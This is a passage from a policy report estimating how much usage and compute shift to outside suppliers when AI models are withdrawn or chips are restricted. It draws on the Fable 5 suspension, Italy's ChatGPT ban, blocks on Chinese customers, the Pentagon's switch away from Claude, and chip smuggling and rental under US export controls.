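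That conclusion looks much weaker when usage is measured in tokens instead of shares. The table multiplies each developer's share by OpenRouter's approximate weekly total. For GLM, it adds up the post's daily figures instead, because the reported share of zero can't be right. The previous model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, and the post's shares apparently count only GLM-5.2.

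| Prompt tokens per week, trillions | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 2.5 | about 2.3 |
| All developers | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

By late June, Anthropic was processing about 0.3 trillion fewer tokens a week than in the launch week, while GLM was processing about 1.9 trillion more. Anthropic might have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. Compared with that share, its shortfall would be about 1 trillion tokens a week, still only around half of GLM's gain. Anthropic's traffic was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch.

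The daily figures fit a rush from Fable 5 to GLM even less well. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the withdrawal, GLM handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Its use jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The new model cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, and two popular coding tools added it that day, so use would probably have jumped even without the withdrawal. Programmers who had just lost Fable 5 may have been keener to try it, but these records can't show how much that added to the jump.

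OpenAI's growth may be a better sign of displaced work. Its weekly use rose by about 0.6 trillion tokens after the withdrawal, although GPT-5.6 was not yet generally available. Token counts also overstate GLM's gain. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens for work that took GPT-5.5 about 16,000. If those figures were typical, OpenAI's extra 0.6 trillion tokens represented about 38 million tasks and GLM's extra 1.9 trillion about 45 million. Customers who moved to OpenAI would still be using a company likely to join a slowdown.

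Payment records don't show businesses leaving Anthropic in large numbers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that bought AI used model-serving platforms, Ramp's rough proxy for open-weight and Chinese models, and 93.2% of those platform users also paid Anthropic. These figures count customers, so they miss firms that moved only part of their work.

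Revenue is more sensitive to that kind of partial move. A press article in the Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the limits on Fable, and later rebounded. Many customers had barely started using Fable 5, so some of the lost revenue may have been new spending that never began.

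Developers' online comments showed a stronger reaction than any of these records. *Quantitative Analysis* describes how posters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, first blamed the government, then turned on Anthropic when Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Some called the new terms a bait and switch. These posts are weak evidence that customers left, because complaining online takes little effort and the share of businesses paying Anthropic kept rising, to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August.

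#### Three days on sale

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most enterprises had not yet built it into their products in any meaningful way. A programmer who lost it on Friday evening could go back on Monday to whatever they had used the week before. If the model had been on sale for a year, customers would have written prompts, built tools and obtained security approvals for it, and withdrawing it would have been far more disruptive.

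Older Claude models remained available, which limits the inference even more. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* refers to an automatic fallback to Opus-class or Sonnet-class models, so some customers' requests could stay with Anthropic without anyone choosing a new supplier. Gartner advised firms not to rely on that fallback for risky work, and warned that people might have to take back some tasks that needed a frontier model. A slowdown that withdrew only the newest models would leave the same fallback available. If it also withdrew Opus 4.8 and its rivals, customers would have to search much more widely for a replacement.

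Demand for Fable 5 was also modest after it returned. In July it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Opus 4.8 was the largest item in Ramp's July breakdown of Anthropic spending, at 28%, according to Willison's weblog. Ramp blames Fable 5's price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tighter terms probably put some customers off too, so 6% may understate the share Fable 5 would have had in June. But Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms, which biases the estimate upwards.

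Customers couldn't get the best American alternative either. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). For about a week, therefore, the newest models of two leading developers were not generally available. This was probably the nearest thing yet to a joint deployment pause, but it was too short, and too close to the launch of GLM-5.2, to estimate a leakage rate from it.

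### Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available throughout.

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and programmers mostly used it by pasting questions and code into a chat window. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured how the ban affected programmers' work. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They then subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. This should cancel out anything that affected programmers across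 Europe equally, such as the run-up to Easter. The method assumes that both groups' output would have changed in the same way without the ban, which is plausible because it had moved similarly beforehand.

Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered, although the ban had more than three weeks left. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban, and found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. Many users seem to have kept using ChatGPT this way.

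The 50% figure should be treated with caution because Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper that reported it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The new paper used daily records of more than 36,000 GitHub users and found no such general collapse. Less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%.

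*Beyond Code* points out that all of these estimates are too small because they count people who evaded the ban as having lost access. If 30% of Italian developers had kept their access, for example, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 12.4% among those who lost it. Nobody knows the true proportion. The evidence on evasion covers all internet users in Italy, not just programmers.

Location-hiding tools work only while a model is still available somewhere else. They could undermine a ban in one country or a rule that countries applied on different dates, but not a worldwide withdrawal by the members of a slowdown. The size of the Italian disruption is also a poor guide to what would happen today. AI agents now do long stretches of work that programmers did themselves in 2023, so losing a model could be more disruptive, though there are also many more models to switch to.

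### Blocks on customers in China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese developers reached its API through proxies or overseas accounts. In June 2024 the company told them it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free tokens and help moving software to their own models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible businesses in China through its Azure cloud, so some customers could keep using them despite the block.

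Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operated. A Chinese firm could no longer keep its access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Zhipu responded with another migration offer, this time for Claude users, that included a cheap coding subscription.

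These offers show how quickly a supplier can react to a rival's withdrawal. But because the tokens are free and the subscriptions are cheap, the supplier may at first collect little of the revenue its rival lost.

The counts of free tokens don't show how many customers accepted the offers. Chinese models were becoming much better and cheaper during these years, especially after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so customers would have moved to them in growing numbers even without a block.

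Some customers stayed with the American models by buying from unofficial resellers, who get access through accounts in permitted countries and sell it on. Researchers who tested such services found that some supplied a weaker model than the one they advertised. Resale can make the leakage figures too high, because customers who appear to have left may still be using the same developer's model through a reseller. It can also make them too low when a reseller substitutes another model without the customer knowing.

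According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that further US restrictions could limit its service to China-linked customers, and that competitors in less regulated regions could then develop and grow faster. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is a forecast of substitution that isn't based on measurements.

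### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that replacing a model can be slow for a large, security-conscious organisation. Anthropic had asked for contract terms barring the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced that he was shutting the company out of the federal government. Ma (2026) reported for Fortune that he gave the Pentagon six months to comply because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies with permission to work in classified settings. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

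Every other developer's models stayed available when the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who use them takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Officials began bringing in OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud but expected the change to take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

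Air Force Times found that some users resisted the transition. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another worried about recertification, or proving again that a changed system is secure, which could take months. Some users delayed switching, and others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. Parameter, a less reliable source, gives 12 to 18 months for the whole transition.

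Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, predicted little disruption. He said the department had already been adopting alternatives, according to MeriTalk. On 1 May, about two months after the designation, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks. They include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). The agreements did not complete the switch, because each system that used Claude still needed testing and approval. Two months is therefore best read as a minimum for switching in an organisation of this kind, even under orders from the president.

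The case provides little evidence about how good the replacements were. No published test compares the Pentagon's work before and after the switch, and both the contractors who liked Claude and the officials who wanted it gone had reasons to slant their accounts.

### Speed, destination and persistence

| Case | How long access was lost | Speed of adjustment | Main destinations | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
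| Fable 5, worldwide | 18 days | Immediate for most users | Probably older Claude models, with some work going to OpenAI and GLM | Anthropic kept gaining business customers |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | Days | ChatGPT itself through location-hiding tools, and probably Bing | Access returned, so there was little reason to stay away |
| American models in China | Indefinitely | Local offers within days; customers' own moves unmeasured | Chinese suppliers, Azure and unofficial resellers | Probably much of it, because the blocks remain |
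| Claude at the Pentagon | Indefinitely | Months | OpenAI, Google and xAI | Contracts with several suppliers |

Individuals and small teams adjusted within days, while the Pentagon took months. Most businesses would presumably fall somewhere in between. Technical difficulty explains little of the difference, since even the Pentagon could change the model in minutes. The delay came from security approval and retraining, which would still be needed under a joint pause.

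People also seem to switch models more slowly when they expect the old one to return. Some Pentagon users prepared for a settlement, and Fable 5's customers had reason to wait because Anthropic had promised to restore access as soon as possible. A slowdown with a credible end date might therefore cause less switching than an open-ended one, even in its first weeks. The members would lose that advantage if they kept extending the deadline.

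Customers mostly took the nearest available option: an older version of the same model, the same model by another route, or a rival on the same approved list. Chinese suppliers had their clearest opening in China, where customers could not openly buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. That situation resembles a joint withdrawal more closely than the other cases. But Chinese rules also restrict foreign AI services, and local suppliers have advantages in language, price and data storage that they would not have in the United States. A diversion ratio based on China, if anyone could calculate one, would probably overstate the share of American customers who would switch to Chinese suppliers.

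The error is in a different direction for the Pentagon. It shifted almost none of its lost use to outsiders, because it could still buy American rivals' models and a Chinese supplier was out of the question. If all the likely members had withdrawn together, it would have had to run an open-weight model on its own machines, get an exemption, or do without. Governments would very likely exempt themselves.

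### Whether buyers kept a backup

Forrester responded to the June withdrawal by telling companies to test fallback models before they needed them, keep exploring models they could run locally, and consider suppliers in other regions as a reserve, though it called the urge to flee to a non-US provider "understandable and wrong". Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* told chief information officers to budget for a minimum set of backups. If many buyers followed this advice, demand would shift faster to models not covered by a later pause.

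Ramp's payment records show little sign of a surge after the withdrawal. The share of AI-buying businesses using model-serving platforms grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June. It then grew by about 0.3 points a month to reach 6.4% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. This measure misses businesses that turned to a second American supplier or hosted models themselves, and large companies may take longer than two months to approve a change.

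CKEditor's *LLM Model Fallback Is a Product Strategy* reports that the share of customers using several providers rose from 23% to 40% in ten months at Portkey, which sells software for routing requests between models. However, the Azure records show that companies had been adding models for years, and nothing ties this increase to Fable 5. Portkey's customers, like OpenRouter's, can also probably switch models more easily than most.

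A company's plan to switch to a backup AI vendor may fail in practice. In a survey by the automation company Zapier from before the June withdrawal, 89% of business leaders believed they could change AI vendor within a month. Of those who had tried, 58% said the attempt had failed or taken far more effort than they expected, Pipeline reported. The leaders may have been thinking only of changing the software, which is quicker than the rest of the switch.

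The best evidence of a lasting change comes from the Pentagon, which had depended on Claude in its classified systems. Michael said that it needed "more than one option, ideally all options", and the May agreements made that possible. But other American suppliers would offer little protection if they all joined the same slowdown. After four AI vendors had problems on 3 September, Info-Tech Research Group similarly said that backups help only if they fail independently. It also warned that automatic switching can overload the suppliers still working.

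A second supplier's effect on leakage depends on whether that supplier is part of the joint withdrawal. Suppose that in the first month, companies with a tested outside backup send 60% of their displaced work to outsiders, and all other companies send 20%. If the prepared companies account for 10% of displaced work, the leakage rate is 24%. If their share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 32%. Adding another participant in the withdrawal as a backup would change neither figure.

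Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could again impose restrictions like June's, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That possibility gives its customers a continuing reason to prepare, and each sudden withdrawal gives them another reason to pay for an alternative that a later order cannot restrict. A government that expects to need a long pause one day therefore has some reason to use short ones sparingly.

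## What chip export controls show about evasion and delay

A developer outside a slowdown that wins customers from its members still needs chips to turn the added revenue into a better model. Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit Chinese developers' computing power, mainly for military reasons. Its export controls provide the longest record of how AI developers get around a restriction and how it still hinders them.

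### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

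Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then relented in July. China then limited H20 imports itself. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set new terms for selling certain chips to China. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

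The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that never enter China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company.

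According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

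### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale to a company outside China, which passes the chips on through intermediaries. Nobody records the total, so researchers estimate it from court cases, customs data and journalists' interviews with sellers.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year (CNAS, 2023). In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. If both estimates are roughly right, smuggling grew about a hundredfold within a year or so of the tighter rules.

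CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers, and CNAS allowed for 38 to 150. The volume per seller is much harder to estimate, and CNAS's range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year accounts for most of the uncertainty in its total.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways, from chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from chips resold. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. The resale estimate mostly follows CNAS's method and gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The diversion estimate starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure for allegations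 that may be false and raises it for undiscovered smuggling, which brings it to about 530,000.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling is largely a guess. If 300,000 smuggled chips are known, the total would be 375,000 if 80% of smuggling had been detected, but 3 million if only 10% had. Epoch's central assumption is a 25% detection rate, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

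| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, built its 2025 figure on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges in half of its model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

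Epoch's diversion estimate and trade statistics provide more independent checks on the scale of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the price per chip in the largest criminal case. But customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as countries classifying goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

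Estimates of the share of China's computing power that came from smuggled chips depend on whether the total includes computing power rented abroad. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips to that total, they would make up about 35% of it (19% to 57% across Epoch's range). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger total of 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) because it includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's own estimate of smuggled computing power is 16% of that total.

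### What prosecutions and Huang's testimony add

Epoch's list of allegations includes cases as small as a college student carrying six chips, but two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. Epoch estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China, all in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most ended up there.

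The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in its data centres. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Excluding Megaspeed would reduce the total for known cases from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about Megaspeed in the Senate on 3 December 2026. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

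Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments and that the Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's admission that Nvidia chips have been smuggled matters mostly because he had a commercial reason not to make it. The estimates already assumed that smuggling was happening, but how much has occurred is still unknown.

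The size of the two main cases is moderately good news for enforcement. Thousands of small couriers would be almost impossible to stop, but a company that buys tens of thousands of chips has to deal with the manufacturer, rent buildings and use a lot of electricity. The list may exaggerate how concentrated evasion is, because big cases attract more attention from prosecutors and journalists.

### Renting abroad, permitted chips and domestic production

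Smuggling and remote access are different activities, and treating them as one overstates how much of the evasion was illegal. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listing them together as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls. A smuggled chip crosses the border illegally, but when a Chinese company rents computing power, the chip stays in Malaysia or Singapore and only data crosses the border. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, though some arrangements broke other restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's new statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal contestable.

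Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results home. Customers can usually connect to such data centres over the internet instead.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is almost half of the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, so it is more an upper bound than a plausible estimate. Subtracting Epoch's total of about 1.9 million for chips inside China from ChinaTalk's broader total of 2.8 million leaves about 900,000. This is only a rough guess because the two totals come from different models, but it suggests that renting may have supplied more computing power than smuggling.

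China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025. These provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

Illegal chips appeal to buyers partly because of their price. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for the legal H20. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, or about $35,000 if resellers doubled it. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because the chip has plenty of memory and is better at answering users' requests than its raw speed suggests. For training, though, smuggled chips were probably much cheaper than legal ones.

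Domestic production has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. However, Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

| Response to the controls | Estimated size | Period | Status under US rules |
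|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Illegal |
| Renting abroad | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | From chips sold since 2022 | Generally legal until 19 November 2026; large users' suppliers now need a licence |
| Buying permitted chips | About 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s | 2024 to April 2025 | Legal |
| Domestic production | Less than 4% of Nvidia's output | 2026 | Legal, though the US restricts some manufacturing equipment |

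### Whether the leak defeated the controls

Epoch reports that illegal chips resold in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, a broker resold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. Buyers would have had no reason to pay this premium if smuggling and renting had cancelled out the controls. Chips were therefore still scarce in China, and the same budget bought half to two-thirds as much computing power as it would have elsewhere.

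Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has also gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch's analysis of customs and production records. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

These gaps can't be due entirely to the controls. American companies have much more money to spend on chips, and Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even without the controls.

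Smuggled chips are also less useful for frontier training than the same number would be in one developer's hands. Epoch's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI owned at the end of 2025, but the smuggled chips went to many Chinese buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A firm can run a model on that many chips, but it can't train one that competes with the best American models.

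#### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reports from November 2026 describe more directly how the shortage affects developers. Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, that month, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said the new rule on overseas computing could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected that interval to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

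These accounts are better evidence of dependence on rented chips than evidence that the chip rule has already slowed development. The rule was only a week old, and data centres still had almost three months to apply for licences. The source who explained Z.ai's existing delay blamed it partly on American developers' better defences against distillation. Companies that want looser rules also have some reason to tell journalists that the rules are hurting them badly.

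Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, compared with the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. The company says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the shortage pushed Z.ai to get similar performance from a smaller model, and its abilities were delayed less than its largest model was.

DeepSeek's chief executive has called chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls. A Chinese developer has little reason to overstate how well American policy works, so the statement carries some weight, though it doesn't show how large the barrier is.

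#### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in what the models can do. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh of America's computing power would be about two years behind. By the measures discussed earlier, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about two to eight months behind. Even *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag under the latest restrictions at no more than nine months.

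Part of the explanation is distillation, which Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes as a way to undercut the chip controls. Chinese developers have also found cheaper training methods, and they can concentrate their best chips on a few important models, while national chip totals also include those used to recommend videos or answer customers.

The controls probably worked, in that Chinese developers had fewer chips, paid more for them and released some models later. But they reduced capability much less than computing power. A slowdown that relied on chip controls to hold outsiders back would probably delay them by only months, unless it also restricted distillation.

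### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. The best evidence is what Chinese companies now buy. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed from about 90%, and Huawei has overtaken it as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba and Tencent would have had much less reason to order so many Huawei chips and adapt their software to them if they could have bought Nvidia's best products freely.

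SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thinks China can make far more AI chips. It estimated that SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could produce tens of millions a year.

But processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI considers this the main bottleneck and expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Even smuggling ten times as much usable memory as China produces would not make Huawei competitive. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed much higher production than public estimates supported, but still projected that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

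Both sides can be right, because Chinese chips have replaced most of Nvidia's legal sales in China but not the computing power China would have had without the controls. Huawei's output can also grow every year while shrinking as a percentage of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

It is less clear how much of Huawei's rise the controls caused. China was already subsidising domestic chips before 2022, and in 2025 its government discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. The controls probably sped up a policy that Beijing wanted anyway. That acceleration matters little for a slowdown lasting a year or two, because new factories and memory production lines take longer than that to build. A restriction lasting a decade would give Chinese suppliers time to solve the memory problem, and none of these forecasts goes beyond 2030.

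### The leakage rate of a chip control

A control can leak heavily and still limit supply, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that without controls, China would have obtained 20% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 4 million. (The 20% is invented, because nobody knows what China would have bought.) Legal purchases and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million, so the controls removed 2.8 million.

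Smuggling restored 660,000 of the H100-equivalents that the controls took away from Chinese developers, a leakage rate of 24%. Adding the lowest estimate for renting, 670,000, doubles the rate to about 48%, which would still leave developers without more than half of the lost computing power. But if they rented 2.1 million H100-equivalents, which is well within the possible range, leakage would reach 100% and the controls would have changed only where the chips were and what they cost.

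Renting is the most important unknown in the calculation, and governments can do something about it. Epoch estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Four of them are cloud providers that know who their large customers are, so checking rentals is much easier than searching for smuggled servers. Smaller data centres in Asia are harder to supervise, and some of the largest Chinese users have rented through them.

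CNAS's figures suggest that smuggling was negligible for about a year after the first controls and large by the second year. Epoch estimates that the computing power smuggled each year then tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, mostly because smugglers moved to newer chips. A new restriction might therefore hold well at first and leak more as buyers find suppliers. If a slowdown began now, evasion in China would probably grow sooner, because the sellers and intermediaries are already in business.

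When one group of buyers gives up chips, others can buy them, as with carbon leakage. After the new rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from its end-of-October level, according to The Business Times. Other factors may have contributed to the price drop. If a slowdown's members also bought fewer chips, the export controls would keep some of the surplus from Chinese developers, but not from an American developer outside the slowdown, such as Meta.

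The January 2026 rule might tighten automatically during a slowdown. It limits China's purchases of each permitted chip to half of American purchases, so China's limit would fall if a slowdown reduced American purchases. But the drafters were presumably thinking of shortages, and a government could change the percentage at any time.

### Why model weights are harder to control

Chips are close to an ideal target for export controls. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone accounts for up to two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing power, so a government can reach most of the supply through one company. Chips are also physical objects that pass through customs and need electricity and cooling wherever they go, and false declarations about them leave gaps in trade statistics. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips appear to have evaded the controls.

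Each smuggled chip provides only one chip's worth of computing power, so if enforcement stops 90% of shipments, buyers get 10% of what they wanted. Model weights are different because a single leaked file can be copied without limit. Stopping 90% of attempts to steal or send the file achieves very little if the other 10% succeed, and enforcement can't stop the spread of weights that a developer has already published.

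The United States has never seriously tested a control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export some of them, but the government never enforced it. A November 2026 rule removed that category of control.

Chip controls can limit how widely outsiders use a model they have copied, since every installation needs hardware. But the smallest practical installation of Kimi K3 needs about 16 chips, and the November rule applies to data centres that supply the equivalent of about 760, so a company could run dozens of copies without reaching the threshold. The rule can make it hard to train a frontier model or serve one to millions of people, but a firm could still replace a withdrawn model with one it has downloaded.

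## What trade sanctions show about substitution over time

Smuggled AI chips leave few records, and estimates of their number vary more than fivefold. The trade sanctions on Russia are easier to study. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Japan and other countries banned exports of thousands of products to Russia. Russian firms looked for replacements, and most of what they found passed through customs somewhere, so economists can measure how much of the lost supply the firms replaced, from where and how soon.

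### Counting the excess

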